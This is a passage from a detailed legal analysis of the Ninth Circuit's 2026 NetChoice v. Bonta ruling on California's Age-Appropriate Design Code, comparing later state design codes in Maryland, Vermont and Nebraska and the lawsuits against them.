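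These are good reasons to restrict some profiling, but some of Fairplay's figures are unreliable. The brief puts worldwide spending on digital advertising to children at $2.9 billion in 2021, then repeats a forecast that child-targeted advertising would reach $5.39 trillion by the end of 2024, more than 1,800 times as much.

Freeman objected in 2023 that profiling can also help children. Fairplay answered that the Act allows profiling in children's best interests, so its defense depended on a phrase the courts later found too vague.

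Courts apply the rule against vague laws more strictly when a law affects speech. California said that "materially detrimental" plainly means meaningful harm to a child's physical or mental state or overall health and happiness. Its examples were using a child's data to connect the child with an abuser or to recommend tobacco or gambling.

The Ninth Circuit called these extreme examples and asked about "sleep loss, distraction, or hurt feelings". Suppose a video service uses a girl's viewing history to choose the next episode, and she goes to bed 20 minutes late. California's definition does not make clear whether that is a meaningful harm. The Act also refers to harm to "a child", so a company with millions of young users could be liable because one of them reacted badly.

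California defended the phrase "best interests of children" by pointing to family law, where judges use a similar standard to decide custody. The court replied that a custody judge studies a particular child's circumstances, whereas a company would have to decide in advance what is best for every child who might use its service.

California also argued that a company is liable for detrimental uses only if it knows, or has reason to know, about the harm. The court answered that this limit does not help a company that cannot tell what counts as harm. The dark patterns ban failed for the same reason. The Act defines dark patterns, but it does not explain which harmful actions a company must avoid encouraging.

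The ruling is strongest on the ban on detrimental uses of data, where the vague term is the only test. It is less convincing on the limits on collecting and reusing data, where "best interests" appears only in an exception. A company could comply without interpreting the phrase by collecting only the data the service needs and using it only for its original purpose. Two of the three prohibitions in the dark patterns ban also don't contain the vague terms. They forbid encouraging children to provide unnecessary data or to give up privacy protections.

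EPIC's *Ninth Circuit Deals Another Blow to Big Tech's Campaign for Broad Immunity* (2026) emphasizes that the ruling did not find that the limits violate companies' speech rights. Freeman had found NetChoice unlikely to win its facial First Amendment challenge to them. EPIC argues that the legislature could therefore remove the vague language and keep most of the substance.

### The lost chance to fix violations

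The 2024 ruling in NetChoice's favor blocked the assessment and the cure period that depends on it, which gave companies 90 days to fix violations. California can now seek penalties without first giving companies that time.

NetChoice (2024) argued that the rest of the Act could not remain in force without the assessment provisions, because they were critical to its passage. Under California law, this part of the severability test depends on whether the legislature would have preferred the remaining law to no law. Freeman noted that legislators had considered versions with no cure period and with a 45-day period, but passed the bill only after extending the period to 90 days.

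The Ninth Circuit did not think this showed that the cure period was decisive. The August 2022 amendments also changed the age estimation and dark patterns provisions and exempted broadband services and physical products, so any of these changes might have won votes. NetChoice also said that without the cure period the Act would become a "punitive, strict liability regime", meaning one that punishes companies without proof of fault. The court doubted this because California apparently still has to prove negligence or intent. It sent the issue back to Freeman.

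### What is blocked, and who won?

The Ninth Circuit's ruling took effect on April 3, 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *April 3 Update* (2026). The Act's main section contains 18 numbered duties and prohibitions. Nine are blocked, eight are enforceable, and lawyers disagree about one.

| Provision | Status | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Impact assessments, mitigation plans and disclosure to the Attorney General | Blocked | 2024 First Amendment ruling |
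| Detrimental uses of a child's data | Blocked | Vagueness |
| Default profiling, unnecessary data collection and reuse of data | Blocked | Vagueness |
| Dark patterns | Blocked | Vagueness |
| Enforcing the company's published policies | Disputed | California did not appeal this part |
| Age estimation, or protection for everyone | Enforceable | Sent back for a fuller record |
| Private default settings, clear terms, monitoring signals and privacy tools | Enforceable | Not challenged separately in the second round |
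| Limits on precise location data and on data used to estimate age | Enforceable | Not challenged separately in the second round |

Wiley lists the duty to enforce published policies as in effect. In *Ninth Circuit Issues Mixed Ruling on California Age-Appropriate Design Code Act*, Marmor (2026) counts it as blocked because California did not appeal that part of Freeman's order. The opinion supports both readings. A footnote says this duty was not at issue, but the final paragraph lifts the injunction on everything except the law's limits on data use and dark patterns.

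Freeman also has to reconsider the definition of what the Act covers, the age estimation rule and severability. The private settings rule could face a new challenge because it allows a less private default only if that serves "the best interests of children", a phrase the court found too vague elsewhere in the Act.

Both sides claimed victory. NetChoice said that five of the six substantive provisions it had challenged were still blocked. That is accurate for the six provisions in the appeal: age estimation, the four limits on data use and the dark patterns ban. But it leaves out the provisions that NetChoice did not challenge separately, which came back into force when the court lifted the injunction against the whole Act.

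Those provisions are part of the reason Common Sense Media's *Statement on NetChoice v. Bonta Ruling* (2026) called the decision a "huge win". But the group overstated the ruling when it said the court had upheld much of the Act. The judges decided only that NetChoice had not yet proved enough to block it. Bloomberg Government's *NetChoice's California Internet Law Win is Partly Reversed* (2026) reported more accurately that the court had partially undone NetChoice's earlier win.

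California did better on the legal principles than in practice. Its coverage definition survived, and NetChoice now has to build a much larger record. But the law firm Cooley's *NetChoice v. Bonta* (2026) notes that several of the Act's most consequential provisions remain blocked, including most of its limits on how companies profit from children's data.

### Since the ruling

The 2026 opinion lists briefs from Common Sense Media, EPIC, a group of design researchers and others, but none from Fairplay. Fairplay also does not appear to have published a statement on the ruling.

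The Attorney General can enforce the unblocked provisions, but the law firm Kilpatrick warns in *Ninth Circuit Allows Key Provisions of the California Age Appropriate Design Code* that doing so could prompt a new vagueness or as-applied challenge. NetChoice said it looked forward to "making a full showing" in the district court. Johnson (2026), who had filed Common Sense Media's brief in the case, wrote in May in *The Ninth Circuit Provides a Potential Roadmap for Future Child Safety Laws* that the two sides would either keep litigating or reach an agreement. As of July, NetChoice's timeline listed nothing after March 12, and no agreed pause in enforcement appears to have become public since.

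In November 2024, NetChoice filed a separate case, also called *NetChoice v. Bonta*, against SB 976, a 2024 California law restricting personalized social media feeds for minors. In September 2025, a different Ninth Circuit panel largely rejected the challenge, holding that the law's focus on social media did not make the whole law content-based. The judges in the design code case relied on that decision when they considered the design code's coverage.

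Judge Edward Davila then refused to block SB 976 in three related cases on August 5, 2026. *Judge won't block California's addictive-feeds law* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Davila saw personalized feeds as a "mirror" of users' own interests rather than protected speech. *New York and California Age Gating Rules Go Into Effect* (Alajaji, 2026) lists SB 976 among three California laws due to take effect on January 1, 2027.

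## Have later state codes avoided the California law's problems?

Vermont's and Nebraska's 2025 codes avoid two of the California Act's main problems. They require no impact assessments and leave out the phrases the Ninth Circuit found too vague. Maryland's 2024 code still requires assessments and refers to the "best interests of children". Vermont's code has other weaknesses, because it holds companies to a broad duty of care and leaves them to work out how carefully to check users' ages. NetChoice sued over it on November 24, 2026, about five weeks before it was due to take effect.

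### Maryland kept the assessment

Governor Wes Moore signed the Maryland Kids Code on May 9, 2024, according to the Office of the Governor of Maryland's *Bill Signings*, and it took effect on October 1. Fairplay supported it as a member of the Maryland Kids Code Coalition. Tech Policy Press' *Maryland Kids Code Becomes Law* lists 5Rights and Accountable Tech as other members. Marisa Shea, who works for 5Rights and lives in Maryland, said in 5Rights Foundation's *Child protection laws signed in Maryland and passed in Vermont* that the state had "just made history".

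When Moore signed Maryland's bill, Judge Freeman had already blocked the California Act, but the Ninth Circuit had not yet ruled. Maryland kept the impact assessment anyway, for services that children are "reasonably likely" to use, and set the same fines as California.

NetChoice sued to block Maryland's Kids Code in the federal district court for Maryland on February 3, 2025. It wrote that the state had restricted speech "under the guise of protecting minors' privacy online". NetChoice claims that the code violates the First Amendment and conflicts with COPPA, according to MediaPost's *Tech Group Sues To Block Maryland Kids Code*. *NetChoice sues to block Maryland’s Kids Code* reports that the group also argues regulators could interpret the "best interests of children" however they liked and enforce the law selectively.

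On November 24, 2025, the court refused to dismiss NetChoice's challenge to the Maryland Kids Code. Perkins Coie's *NetChoice Challenge of Maryland Kids Code Moves Forward* says the judge found that NetChoice had adequately alleged violations of the First and Fourteenth Amendments and a conflict with federal law. At that stage a judge assumes the plaintiff's allegations are true, so the ruling does not mean the code is unconstitutional. The code stayed in effect while the case moved to discovery, in which the two sides gather evidence.

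Maryland was therefore free to enforce an assessment requirement much like the one courts had blocked in California. The Ninth Circuit's rulings don't bind courts in Maryland, which is in the Fourth Circuit. But if the Maryland court finds them persuasive, both the assessment requirement and the "best interests" standard are at risk of being blocked.

### Vermont tried twice

Vermont's legislature passed a design code in 2024, but Governor Phil Scott vetoed it that June. An override passed the House but failed in the Senate. In its *Press releases*, Issue One, a political reform group that had supported the bill, blames lobbying by technology companies.

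Fairplay's executive director, Josh Golin, testified on the second bill, S.69, before a Senate committee on February 21, 2025, and a House committee on April 8, according to the witness lists in the Vermont General Assembly's *S.69 (Act 63)* (2025). Amy Bos of NetChoice also testified on both days.

Vermont legislators knew a lawsuit was likely. Privacy Daily's *Vermont Age-Appropriate Design Code Bill Advances to House Floor* (2025) reported that the House committee amended the bill in response to a recent ruling against the California Act. Todd Daloz of the Vermont Attorney General's office told the committee, "Yes, there's litigation risk here", but said that protecting children was important. NetChoice's *Legislative Analysis* (2025) told the same committee that the bill still violated the First Amendment and was still too vague. Supporters in the legislature disagreed, writing in VTDigger's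 *Big Tech doesn’t want you to know what’s happening to your kids* (2025) that they had "removed any provision that regulated speech".

Scott signed the bill on June 12, 2025. The Vermont General Assembly's *An act relating to an age-appropriate design code* (2025) set an effective date of January 1, 2027, giving the Attorney General about 18 months to write detailed rules.

Vermont's final text defines the services it covers differently from California's law. Freeman had held that California's definition was content-based, and some of its indicators refer to content such as cartoons and celebrities. Vermont dropped those indicators. Three of its four indicators depend on whether minors make up at least 2% of the audience. The fourth, whether a service is directed to children as defined by COPPA, can still involve looking at content. The Ninth Circuit later rejected Freeman's view of the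 California definition, so Vermont may have changed more than it needed to. Still, Johnson recommends that future laws define coverage by audience or design features rather than content.

Lexology Pro's *Vermont enacts children’s online privacy law that may muddle corporate compliance* (2025) warned that the law's phrase "reasonably likely to be accessed" might be too vague. Vermont's 2% threshold is more precise than California's "significant number of children", but a company near 2% may have trouble telling whether it meets the threshold, because the law also limits the personal data it can collect to check.

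### Nebraska wrote specific rules

Governor Jim Pillen requested Nebraska's code. The legislature passed it on May 28, 2025, and it took effect on January 1, 2026, according to 5Rights Foundation's *Nebraska Age-Appropriate Online Design Code Act*. From July 1, the state could seek penalties of up to $50,000 per violation.

The Nebraska Legislature's *Legislative Bill 504* (2025) consists mostly of specific instructions. Companies must let minors turn off infinite scroll, rewards for frequent visits and other features that prolong use, unless the service cannot work without them. They may not send minors notifications between 10 p.m. and 6 a.m., or between 8 a.m. and 4 p.m. on weekdays during the school year. They must also give parents tools to limit a child's time and purchases.

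Nebraska's original law covered few companies because it applied only to those earning at least half their revenue from selling or sharing personal data. The state removed that condition in April 2026, according to Loeb & Loeb's *Nebraska Amends (and Broadens) Its Age-Appropriate Design Code* (2026). The amendments, which took effect on July 17, also added two prohibitions and a right to have data deleted (LexBlog, 2026).

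| | California | Vermont | Nebraska (as passed in 2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Impact assessment | Required, but blocked | None | None |
| Duty owed to children | No uses of data that are "materially detrimental" to a child (blocked) | Data use and design must not cause foreseeable emotional distress or compulsive use, or discrimination | No general duty of care |
| Age assurance | Estimate ages or protect everyone | Attorney General's rules set the methods | No duty to collect data about age; protects users the company knows are minors |
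| "Best interests" and "materially detrimental" | Both used | Neither used | Neither used |

### Is EPIC right about the vague terms?

When the Ninth Circuit ruled in March 2026, EPIC said that the Vermont, Nebraska and South Carolina codes "do not use these vague terms" and that NetChoice therefore could not easily use the ruling against them. The texts of the Vermont and Nebraska laws support EPIC's point about the wording.

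Vermont and Nebraska dropped the term "best interests" along with the exception that contained it. California would let a company collect extra data if it had a compelling reason grounded in children's best interests, whereas Vermont and Nebraska limit companies to the data a service needs. Vermont also bars companies from using a minor's personal data to recommend media, except in a few cases such as a search or a request for more "cat videos". These rules are clearer than California's but stricter. A company that believed a personalized feed would help a child could not offer one on that basis.

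Nebraska's ban on dark patterns likewise has no "materially detrimental" test. It also covers any practice the Federal Trade Commission had identified as a dark pattern by January 2024.

The second part of EPIC's claim is less certain for Vermont. The law defines compulsive use as repetitive use that "materially disrupts" a major life activity, such as sleeping, learning or concentrating. That is more specific than California's "well-being", and it partly answers the Ninth Circuit's question about lost sleep and distraction. But if autoplay keeps a girl up for an extra 20 minutes, the company still has to decide whether the disruption is material. The duty also protects each minor, so a company with millions of users has to consider unusually sensitive ones. It is responsible, however, only for distress or compulsive use it could reasonably foresee.

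Nebraska's code is safer from this objection, because a company can easily check whether it sent a notification at 11 p.m. The code is weaker where it bans advertising "prohibited products", such as alcohol and gambling, to minors, because that rule depends on what is being advertised. But courts give advertising less protection than most other speech.

NetChoice sued South Carolina's Attorney General, Alan Wilson, over the state's code in the federal district court in Columbia in February 2026. It called the code "an unlawful censorship regime" and its requirements "vague and sweeping". Johnson agrees with EPIC that South Carolina tightened its language, but both filed briefs supporting California's law, so neither is neutral.

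### NetChoice's suit against Vermont

NetChoice filed its Vermont suit in the federal district court there against Attorney General Charity Clark. Robinson (2026), in *Big tech sues Vermont over law designed to protect kids’ privacy*, reports that NetChoice's complaint calls the code censorship "styled as a data privacy law". NetChoice says the code violates the free speech rights of companies and their users, and that the state is taking over decisions that belong to parents.

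The Vermont law protects users whom a company knows to be minors, or labels as minors using methods in the Attorney General's rules. It does not directly require **age assurance**, a broad term for methods of estimating or verifying age, so how much checking a company must do depends largely on those rules.

Clark's office proposed an age assurance rule in August 2026. It would require companies to use the least intrusive method reasonably available that achieves the confidence necessary "under the circumstances" (Vermont Attorney General's Office, *Age Assurance Privacy*, 2026). NetChoice objects that the state has not clearly defined this "proportionate age assurance" (Sugue, *NetChoice sues Vermont over age code law*, 2026). The proposed rule also lacks a safe harbor, a method that a company could adopt knowing that it complied.

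This objection is reasonable because a company could err in either direction. The state might decide that a video site needed more certainty than a birth date provides, or that a site that scanned users' faces could have used a less intrusive method. The Attorney General's office says its approach gives companies flexibility and will reduce uncertainty. The statute also requires the office to put privacy and accessibility ahead of accuracy when it writes the rules, so a company in doubt has some reason to choose the less intrusive method.

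NetChoice also argues, as it did in California, that companies would have to collect sensitive information from everyone, including adults. It points to a breach at an identity-verification provider that exposed large numbers of identity documents. Vermont's statute allows companies to collect only the data strictly necessary for age assurance. They must delete that data as soon as they have determined whether the user is a minor, keeping only the age range. Those limits would leave less for a hacker to steal, but some users would still have to hand over data.

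California's law is easier to defend on age estimation than Vermont's because it lets companies protect all users instead of estimating their ages. Vermont's statute doesn't include that option, so the Ninth Circuit's ruling on age estimation will help Vermont less unless the rules provide it.

The Vermont law's **limits on data use** apply only to users a company already knows or has labeled as minors. The company can still analyze other accounts to find minors, so Paul Taske, director of NetChoice's litigation center, went too far when he said the law would "actively prevent websites from using information to remove underage accounts". But suppose a company knows that a user is under 18 and wants to check whether she is under 13. The law may bar it from using data it collected for another purpose, unless another duty in the same chapter of Vermont law requires that use.

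**The duty of care** again raises the question of whether a rule about design is really a rule about speech. NetChoice argues that the code would force companies to police speech. EPIC's *NetChoice Destined to Lose New Lawsuits Against Vermont Age-Appropriate Design Code* replies that NetChoice is "reimagining content-neutral data and design regulations as limits on content".

The text of Vermont's law supports EPIC on this point. Under the law, the content a minor views cannot establish emotional distress, compulsive use or discrimination, and companies need not keep minors from seeing any piece or category of media. Unlike California's assessment, Vermont's duty does not require companies to judge which content is harmful.

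The same provision could make the duty hard to enforce. If a boy feels worse after an evening on a photo-sharing app, the state would have to show that the app's design, rather than the photographs, caused his distress. The state may be able to show this for a public count of likes or a stream of notifications. Showing it is much harder for a feature that decides which photographs he sees, and NetChoice's speech argument is also strongest for that kind of feature.

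Vermont also requires companies to publish information that a court might treat as compelled speech. They must describe each recommendation system's purpose, the data it uses and how much weight each input gets. Fairplay's comparison with ordinary business reporting fits this requirement better than it fit California's assessment, because a company can describe how its system works without predicting whether it will harm anyone.

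The companies have had little time to prepare for the law, which as of December 7 was still due to take effect on January 1. NetChoice says the Attorney General published final rules in October 2026, but on November 19 the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), another technology trade group, was still commenting on revised "proposed" rules. Jones (2026) reports in *CCIA Urges More Time for Businesses to Comply* that the group wanted businesses to have at least 12 months to comply. CCIA also welcomed the revisions for relying less on vague standards and narrowing some requirements to known minors. This is a significant concession from a group that has joined NetChoice in suing other states, though it doesn't show that the rules are clear enough.

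### How the Ohio and Georgia rulings matter

Design codes differ from laws that limit minors' access to social media. Georgia's SB 351, for example, requires platforms to verify every user's age and bars under-16s from opening accounts without a parent's consent. Vermont's code lets a 15-year-old open an account but requires the company to set it to private at the start. EPIC (2025) made this distinction in its testimony for the Vermont bill, which it said would neither ban minors from social media nor block any type of content. *The Vermont Kids Code* (Irwin, 2024) made a similar argument for the earlier bill that Scott vetoed.

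Two federal appeals courts ruled against NetChoice on access laws in 2026. One was the Sixth Circuit, which sided with Ohio in June over its law restricting minors' use of social media. Mike Masnick, the journalist NetChoice had quoted against the California Act, called the decision a victory for "moral panic" in a post collected in Masnick and Gellis's *netchoice*. He argued that the majority relied on selected horror stories and ignored more mixed evidence about social media's effects on children.

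On October 15, the Eleventh Circuit rejected NetChoice's challenge to the Georgia law, mainly because the group had not provided enough evidence for a facial challenge under *Moody*. NetChoice had not given a full list of its members that the law covers, according to excerpts published by Reason. The court did not decide that every application of the law was constitutional.

Neither ruling binds the courts hearing the design code cases, but both help the states. If a state can require parental consent before a teenager opens an account, it is harder to argue that the state can't require private settings once she has one. The Georgia ruling also repeats the Ninth Circuit's demand for detailed evidence, which NetChoice would have to meet to get a whole design code struck down on its face.

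The Eleventh Circuit also held that Section 230 does not override Georgia's limits on targeting advertisements at minors, because those limits govern what platforms themselves do, not what their users post. States could defend a design code's limits on data use in the same way.

The Georgia case helps Vermont less on age assurance. The district court had found Georgia's requirement of "commercially reasonable" age verification too vague, and the Eleventh Circuit reversed that finding only because NetChoice had never made the argument. Vermont's statute also calls for "commercially reasonable" methods, and NetChoice has raised the objection there, so the Vermont court may have to decide whether the phrase is clear enough.
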